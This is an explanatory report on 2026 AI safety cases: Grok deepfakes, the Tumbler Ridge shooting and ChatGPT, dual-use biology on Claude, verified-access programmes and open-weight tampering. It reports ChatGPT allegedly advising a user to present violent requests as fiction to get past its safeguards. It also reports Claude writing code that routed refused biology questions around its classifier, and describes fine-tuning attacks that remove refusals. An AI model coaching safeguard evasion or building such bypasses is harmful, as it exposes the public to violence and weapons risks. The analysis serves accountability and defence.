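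According to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026), Musk was also planning to block revealing or sexualised images only where they were illegal. Apple and Google could have pressured xAI by removing the app from their stores, as they had done with similar apps from smaller developers. An open letter from 28 women's and other advocacy groups asked them to remove it, but as of late January they had not done so.

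Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). This is a more serious failure than the leotards, because a model normally has no information about consent, and here the users had supplied it.

In June 2026 a WIRED investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Dozens of images are few compared with the millions in January, but these are only the ones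 journalists found, and nobody outside the company knows how many they missed.

### The investigations

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and welcomed the restrictions three days later. The timing suggests that pressure from regulators helped bring them about, although X was also facing a public outcry. In February and March Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Although X and xAI had the same owner, Ofcom could not extend the investigation to how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because British online safety law mostly covers what users share with each other or find through search.

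As of its latest update, on 14 October, Ofcom had made no finding against X over the images. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case has been narrowed to illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography on X, which the company fixed immediately. Ofcom says this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before a final decision. The fine could reach 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year.

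In January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. It opened its own case on 26 January. This case concerns the design decision more directly than Ofcom's does, because the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle described the case as still undecided on 3 December. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) credits Grok with drawing more public attention to the problem than any of the small, dubious providers had.

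Privacy regulators' inquiries can cover the creation of a picture even if nobody shares it. The British regulator is investigating both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok and whether it built in appropriate safeguards. Ireland's is examining whether the companies processed people's photos lawfully and designed the system to protect their data, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes. Some governments acted faster by temporarily blocking Grok, which also cut off everyone who used it for something harmless.

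In May 2026 Newsday reported that French prosecutors had sought charges against Musk and X, including denial of crimes against humanity, so the French case covers more than the images. According to Clubic, Musk's rocket company SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents. This is the company's estimate of what it might have to pay, and no regulator had imposed such a fine.

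Ofcom thinks it needs to be able to act faster. It can ask a court to restrict a service in serious cases, but its head of online safety wrote in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, that this process doesn't allow "particularly speedy action". He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take interim measures in an emergency. In January, Ofcom would have had to issue such an order within days to prevent most of the images.

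## Case study: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

X could have stopped most of the Grok images by changing one feature, but OpenAI had to judge whether Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user, was dangerous enough to report to the police. Its staff had read violent conversations on her account eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge at the age of 18.

### What is known

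In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers examined it. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and staff debated whether to report her. The company closed the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, as O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the debate public and reported the company's statement that it had considered alerting the police.

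After the ban, she opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

### Who decided not to call the police

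The plaintiffs' account of this decision has become more specific with each round of lawsuits. In April 2026 victims' families filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders overruled them. According to Reuters reporters Jones and Jones, the suits accuse the leaders of doing so to hide how many violent conversations took place on ChatGPT and to protect a stock-market listing worth nearly $1 trillion.

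Survivors filed 30 more complaints in September. These allege that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him made the decision, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a plaintiff believes something but cannot yet prove it. An amended complaint of 8 December also alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

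OpenAI denies most of this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In its motion to dismiss the cases, the company says Altman was not involved either and that its valuation and public image played no part.

Kwon's statement rules out Lehane as the person who made the decision but does not name who did. The established facts are that staff debated making a report and that the company did not make one. It remains unclear whether the investigators recommended a report as a team, and who turned them down. Internal messages would probably settle both points if the cases get far enough for the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

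### What ChatGPT refused and what it answered

OpenAI says in its motion that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged the user to seek professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that it also wrote violent narratives, discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning, and advised her to present violent requests as fiction to get them past the safeguards. According to the amended complaint, its last message to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

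Both accounts could be true. A count of refusals shows how often a safeguard worked, but not how often it failed or what the user got when it did. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as telling the shooter "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it". According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), Follman's earlier report for the magazine Mother Jones said that ChatGPT had also explained how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but that accusation doesn't dispute that ChatGPT wrote the passages.

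Outsiders can't yet compare the conversations each side chose to quote with the complete logs. On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted conversations secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that she let the parties black out references to third parties and specific guidance on making weapons or explosives. That suggests the court papers contain some such guidance, but it doesn't show how useful the guidance was. The two sides still have to argue over whether to publish the complete logs.

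If the plaintiffs describe it correctly, the advice about fiction is the clearest failure of a built-in safeguard in this case. Requests for violent stories are hard to judge because novelists make them too, but a request for help getting past the safeguards is much easier to judge, and declining it would inconvenience honest users very little.

OpenAI had already acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which explained that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows longer. In its example, ChatGPT might at first direct a user with suicidal thoughts to a hotline, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. Three months after the shooting, OpenAI announced updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually, which it described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive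 conversations* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about the effect of OpenAI's updates in autumn 2025. OpenAI had begun training its models to give "safe completions", partial or general answers where a full one could be dangerous, instead of refusing. The plaintiffs say the updates made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after a series of safe completions she complained about the new version and said she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

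This is decent evidence that she found the new version less helpful, but weaker evidence that the safeguard made anyone safer, because she may have got what she wanted elsewhere.

### Where detection worked and the ban failed

The first stages of enforcement worked. The software picked out her account among those of hundreds of millions of users, and people read the conversations and concluded that she had broken the rules. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government, says that the system flagged her conversations several times that June.

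The ban then failed, although OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence. A ban at least interrupts a fraudster's work, but it does little to interrupt someone who may be planning an attack, and it reveals that the company has noticed them. It can also leave the company knowing less than before, because investigators who were watching one account now have to find another.

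OpenAI cites 1,800 refusals in its defence, but a long series of refused requests about violence is the kind of pattern that should send an account to a human reviewer. If many of the refusals came on the second account, OpenAI's model was repeatedly detecting dangerous requests while its enforcement team did not know that the user was back. If nearly all came before the ban, the reviewers in June 2025 had a great deal of evidence. A breakdown by account would therefore be more informative than the total.

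### The threshold for calling the police

OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary describes a similar test for the June decision, saying that the reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". A threat is credible if the person may carry it out, and imminent if that could happen soon.

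Such a test works in an emergency, as when a user names a school and says he will attack it tomorrow, but it works badly for a danger that builds slowly. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. If so, the fault was in the rule, and better reviewers applying it would have reached the same answer.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. According to O'Leary, reviewers now consider that a dangerous user may never mention "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She writes that the company would report the account if it discovered it today. But anyone who knows about the shooting would make that decision, so a better test of the new criteria is how reviewers handle accounts whose owners have not yet done anything.

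The date of the change also matters. O'Leary wrote in the 26 February letter that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and the company had not answered similar questions the day before. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had banned under the old rule and might have reported hers in time. In March, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked Altman to do this with every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

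O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. By April, OpenAI had adopted firmer wording in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which states that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The 2025 post had said "may". Altman wrote in a letter to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

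### The lawsuits

OpenAI's apology is not an admission that it broke the law, and the company argues in court that it had no legal duty to report the shooter. The victims and their families accuse it of negligence and of aiding and abetting her. The province of British Columbia has also sued, as Moon (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

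OpenAI mainly compares itself with psychotherapists, who have a special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, and says it has no such duty. It also says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any of the plaintiffs. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar defence in a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

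The comparison has some force. A therapist is trained to assess patients and knows each one personally, while OpenAI deals with hundreds of millions of strangers. But the fact that the messages did not name the school is a better answer to the legal claim than to the moral one. Under OpenAI's own revised criteria, reviewers should not expect a dangerous user to name a target. The company's staff had also read some of the messages and thought them serious enough to close the account.

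Courts are generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for what other people independently choose to do, as the law professor Colin Doyle told CBC News in a comment republished by LMU. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Jay Edelson, tries to overcome this reluctance by arguing that ChatGPT took part. "This is not someone typing into Google", he says in *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026).

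His argument concerns the product, while the complaint that OpenAI didn't alert the police concerns the trust and safety team. A judge could accept that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone and still have to decide whether the company is legally responsible for what its model wrote. The plaintiffs would then need to show that the model's answers contributed to the shooting, which is harder than showing that the answers were bad.

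OpenAI also wants Canadian courts to hear the cases. In its September motion, the company points out that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could give evidence are in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The argument serves OpenAI by directing attention to other institutions that might have prevented the attack, and British Columbia has the opposite interest. Still, what those institutions knew is relevant to whether a report from OpenAI would have changed anything. In the summer of 2025, the RCMP would have received an account of violent conversations that may have named no target or date, and nobody can say with confidence what officers would have done with it.

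The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. It plans to hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

### How many users OpenAI reports

In the letter, O'Leary promised work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI publishes figures on its dealings with the authorities, but they are mostly counts of requests that the authorities made to the company. The figures below come from OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

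| Requests from authorities | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. Its transparency page does not include the number of violent users it reported on its own initiative.

The same page does count reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. So a company can report users in large numbers when the content itself is the evidence. A violent conversation is much less conclusive, because most people who write about killing are writing fiction, discussing the news or expressing anger.

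To judge the new threshold for violence, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers examined, banned and referred to the police before and after the rule changed. They would also need to know how many of those referrals the police thought involved a real danger. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the change has led reviewers to refer many more future attackers or many more harmless people.

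### Whether to report more users

When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, much of the public anger was about reporting too much, though six months later the company faced anger for having reported too little. Al-Sibai described the earlier objections in Futurism. Critics feared that pranksters would type threats in somebody else's name to get that person's home raided, that armed officers would arrive during a mental-health crisis, and that OpenAI would have to work out where its users live.

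The law professor Michael Geist still opposes making AI companies liable for failing to report threats. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that liability would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. A company that must pay for every warning it misses has a reason to search more conversations and report doubtful cases, since it bears little of the harm when police visit an innocent person. By contrast, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticises a system that leaves companies free to decide whether to report threats. He told NPR that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

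Although they propose different remedies, Geist and Marple both object to decisions that outsiders can't inspect. Geist's remedy alone would not have got Van Rootselaar reported. Marple's could produce a very large number of reports, because people planning attacks are so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag harmless users. A mistaken report also does more damage than a mistaken ban, since OpenAI can restore a banned account on appeal but can't undo a police visit.

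More reporting might also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including those whom a chatbot could persuade to get help. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicide, saying in a 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Any such deterrent effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record. People in distress are also hard to distinguish from people who are dangerous. ChatGPT's responses urged Van Rootselaar hundreds of times to seek professional help, so they were apparently addressing her as a person in distress as well as a possible danger.

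Some measures stop short of calling the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Both work only if someone has set them up beforehand, and a person planning an attack has little reason to do so.

Preventing banned users from returning would probably be a better first step than lowering the threshold for calling the police. It would affect far fewer innocent users, because it applies only to people whom reviewers have already judged to have broken the rules. It would still reduce privacy, since OpenAI can recognise a returning user only by keeping and comparing details that identify people. In this case, it would have let reviewers assess Van Rootselaar again, closer to the attack, using both the earlier and the new conversations.

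## Dual-use requests and the move to verified users

OpenAI's reviewers could see the violence in Van Rootselaar's messages, but a biologist's messages may contain nothing alarming even when the work behind them is dangerous, because the same experiment can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. Requests that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends are called dual-use. To handle them, Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly rely on verified access, which reserves certain abilities for people and organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

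### Five biology cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and it doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The cases are therefore evidence of risky research that may not have been misuse.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help vaccine developers but also make the virus more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators found that the request came from the reseller platform whose operator returned within days of a ban. The platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. After the ban, its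 developers set it up so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. They also wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards limited Claude's help but did not stop the research.

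In the other three cases, the classifier hardly interfered. A customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the application was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A fourth researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and software for improving on them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The software could also have designed paralysing agents. A fifth redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

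Anthropic banned the accounts of the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, so it didn't have to show that their research was harmful, which might have been difficult. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Why the request does not show the purpose

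A careful offender can ask only for the parts of a project that look beneficial. A person may also be sincere but wrong about what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help, he would have sincerely given it a false explanation of the work's purpose.

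A little probability shows which kinds of evidence can help. A company starts with some odds that a user is planning a weapon, and each request changes them:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the chance that an offender would send that request, divided by the chance that an honest user would. Suppose the odds are 1 to 10,000 at the start, and the user sends a request that offenders are twice as likely to send. The odds rise to only 2 to 10,000, which is far too little to act on. Ten such requests would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability would be about 9%. That is high enough to justify having someone read the conversations. The company can only do this calculation if it has kept the earlier requests. (It also overstates the evidence, because the requests aren't independent. An honest virologist who asks one suspicious question will probably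 ask many.)

If offenders and honest scientists send exactly the same requests, every likelihood ratio r is 1, so the requests don't change the odds that a user is an offender. This is true however accurate the classifier is and however long the company stores the conversations. Only information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and where they work, can change those odds.

### What the cases support

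Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only layer of protection, and that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The cases support the first claim well, but the second goes beyond what they show.

Better classifiers have solved part of the problem. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers objected strongly when Fable 5 rerouted biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Users can now ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But Fable 5 still reroutes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and a more accurate classifier won't change that, because Anthropic considers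 these topics dual-use and blocks them on purpose. In the bird flu case, just extending the strict classifiers to older models would have made a difference.

Longer data retention would have helped with the chikungunya platform, which hid its users' conversations by using a service that stored none. Retention also lets investigators notice details such as the instruction to keep the toxins vague, which is better evidence of the researcher's intentions than the scientific questions are.

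Identity checks would have made it harder for the anonymous customers of the reseller and the platform to get access. But the people in these cases were working scientists, and a check that only confirmed an applicant was a biologist at a real institution might have admitted several of them. To keep them out, Anthropic would have had to decide that their institutions or governments were unacceptable. Verified access therefore replaces a judgment about what someone intends with a judgment about whom they work for. That judgment is easier to make, but it can admit people who intend harm and exclude people who don't.

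The best argument for verified access is that it lets honest scientists use abilities that developers would otherwise block for everyone. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the biological data used to train models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Leaving that data out would make a model less useful to vetted researchers too.

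There is less evidence that verification prevents harm. In the eight months covered by its report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos models, which only selected users can use. It also found none of Fable, which is open to anyone but has strict classifiers, apart from one case of a rival copying a model's answers. So the record to date doesn't show whether checking users works better than blocking requests.

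### How the cybersecurity programmes work

Verified access is most developed in cybersecurity, where defenders need to write and test attacks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
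| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| People covered | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm also needs outside proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A small firm without such proof can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the Specialized tier.

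Approval relaxes only the safeguards on hacking, so a verified security tester still can't get help with restricted biology. Extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. By default, members may test their own organisation's systems and independently look for flaws in other organisations' software, for example under the rules of a bug bounty. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet allow members to build products that let customers instruct the model directly. That rule is meant to stop verified firms from reselling their access to people nobody has checked.

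Project Glasswing was more selective still. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, to about 50 initial partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before models with similar abilities became widely available. The number of flaws found is good evidence that defenders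 used this time, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and customer checks like those banks use (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). They also need a paid account and a physical security key. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, but only the higher tier, Daybreak Red, reduces them on the Astra model, according to OpenAI's help page. Organisations need further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber and can connect to it only from approved internet addresses.

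Neither Anthropic's page on its verification programme nor OpenAI's help page gives the number of people admitted or turned away, so outsiders can't tell how selective these programmes are. They do know roughly how large Glasswing, a smaller programme, became.

### Access for biologists

For biology, OpenAI vets organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They may use the models only for the work described in the approved application, such as developing vaccines or analysing genetic data. Under the contract, the customer does much of the monitoring. The customer must have a named person to oversee access, channels for reporting misconduct and controls against untrustworthy insiders, and must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours.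 It also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim because someone misused the customer's access.

OpenAI keeps its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in a separate programme. It first offered the model to selected business customers in April 2026. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

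Anthropic releases the same model in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is for the public, while vetted biologists can use Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. When Anthropic announced the two models in September, it had enrolled the first participants, and only organisations in the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

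### Zero data retention

Verifying someone once doesn't show what they do afterwards, so these programmes also depend on monitoring. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, had bought AI services on terms known as zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how, under these terms, automated systems analyse each prompt and answer, then discard them. A classifier can still block a single dangerous request, but nobody can compare it with what the same user asked last week or what a linked account is asking today.

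Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, and that logins with stolen passwords are hard to detect without records of normal use. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, hospitals and law firms objected that privacy rules prevented them from letting a supplier store such data.

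The compromise is to store the records in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so for now the company has given up some of the monitoring it had called necessary.

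This arrangement should work well for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know. It would be useless if the customer were the offender, since the offender would receive the warnings. The chikungunya platform falls between these cases. Its users reached Claude through partners that stored no data, so a warning would have helped only if the partner had acted on it. Choosing trustworthy customers in the first place matters more when Anthropic's own staff can see less of the activity.

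In April 2026, organisations with zero data retention could not join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. The current rules require data retention by default, but organisations with an exemption can use the programme for internal work without data retention.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Large institutions can prove their legitimacy more easily because they already have certificates, compliance staff and published security reports, while a two-person laboratory may have none of these. People in some countries can't apply, because Daybreak isn't available everywhere and Anthropic doesn't serve certain regions. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and says the programme is for select institutions that have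 service agreements with it.

The companies have responded partly by subsidizing access. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world (Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026)). OpenAI pays the access costs of vetted developers who work on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. These subsidies help people who could pass the checks but can't afford access. They don't help a virologist in an excluded country, and a free Claude subscription doesn't unlock the restricted biology capabilities.

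Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier with a photo ID and should hear back within two days. OpenAI has no equally simple route for individuals in biology, where its form asks for an organisation.

An overall admission rate could hide the problem. Suppose 90% of honest applicants come from large institutions and 10% from small ones, and a company admits 95% of the first group and half of the second. It could truthfully announce that it had admitted more than 90% of honest applicants. Companies would have to publish rejections by country and size of institution for outsiders to see who was being turned away.

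### Privacy and borrowed identities

A verified user gives the company a passport and, usually, a stored record of what they asked. For a security researcher, that record may list unrepaired flaws in other people's systems. A large business can reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the record in its own cloud account, but an individual researcher has to trust the AI company. Ordinary users don't need to be verified, but a biologist who declines is left with a weaker model.

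Checks can also fail to establish who is actually using the system. Within weeks of the ban, the operator of the chikungunya platform was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for business customers in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that the checks verified the organisation, not each user (IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025)). She thought companies also needed to profile users' behaviour.

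Current programmes go further to guard against stolen credentials. Nobody can copy the login on OpenAI's physical key to another device, so a thief has to steal the key itself. Anthropic requires members of its Defense tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting API keys in that tier from 15 December. Under a seven-day limit, the ShinyHunters affiliate who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week unless he could also steal its replacement.

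None of this stops a verified person from lending out their access or misusing it themselves. The companies' systems can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

### Who decides what is legitimate

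A practitioner's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks make on their customers, and raises the question of whether the company wants to prevent harm or to protect itself from lawsuits. Either motive would lead to much the same programme. More important, the law specifies what banks must check, whereas AI companies largely write their own criteria.

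At least in the United States, developers can't rely on an official list of safe laboratories to verify users. Apart from a programme for certain dangerous organisms and toxins, no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Somebody has to decide who may use a model that could help make a weapon, and a company that releases such a model without deciding has in effect given everyone access.

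Involving the US government gives some of these decisions more public authority and allows them to be based on intelligence that companies lack. It also means a foreign scientist's access may depend on American foreign policy.

Applicants for verified access have little protection against mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion, though Anthropic ties this to activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which check the applicant failed. Withholding the reason makes the checks harder to cheat, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting errors. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new application.

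## Measurements of open-weight models and the services built on them

Verified access works only while the developer controls the model. Someone Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model instead, usually without having to say who they are or what they want it for.

### What changes once people can download a model

An AI company runs its classifiers on its own servers, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out any classifier the developer published with it. Refusal training is part of the model, so an attacker has to alter the model to remove it. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, in this case harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

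In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep refusing harmful requests after such changes. They altered 21 open-weight language models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability, since a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. The most effective attack on each model produced a score above 0.74, even for the five versions of a Llama model that researchers had specially trained to resist alteration. All 21 models were fairly small, and larger models cost more to alter.

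Trust and safety teams lose even more of their tools than designers do when a model's weights are open. If someone runs the model on their own computer, the developer can't read their prompts, ban them or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

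Most users don't know how to remove a model's safeguards, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can do it once and post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so for now the main concern with them is misuse by well-funded groups.

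### A count of image models made for harmful uses

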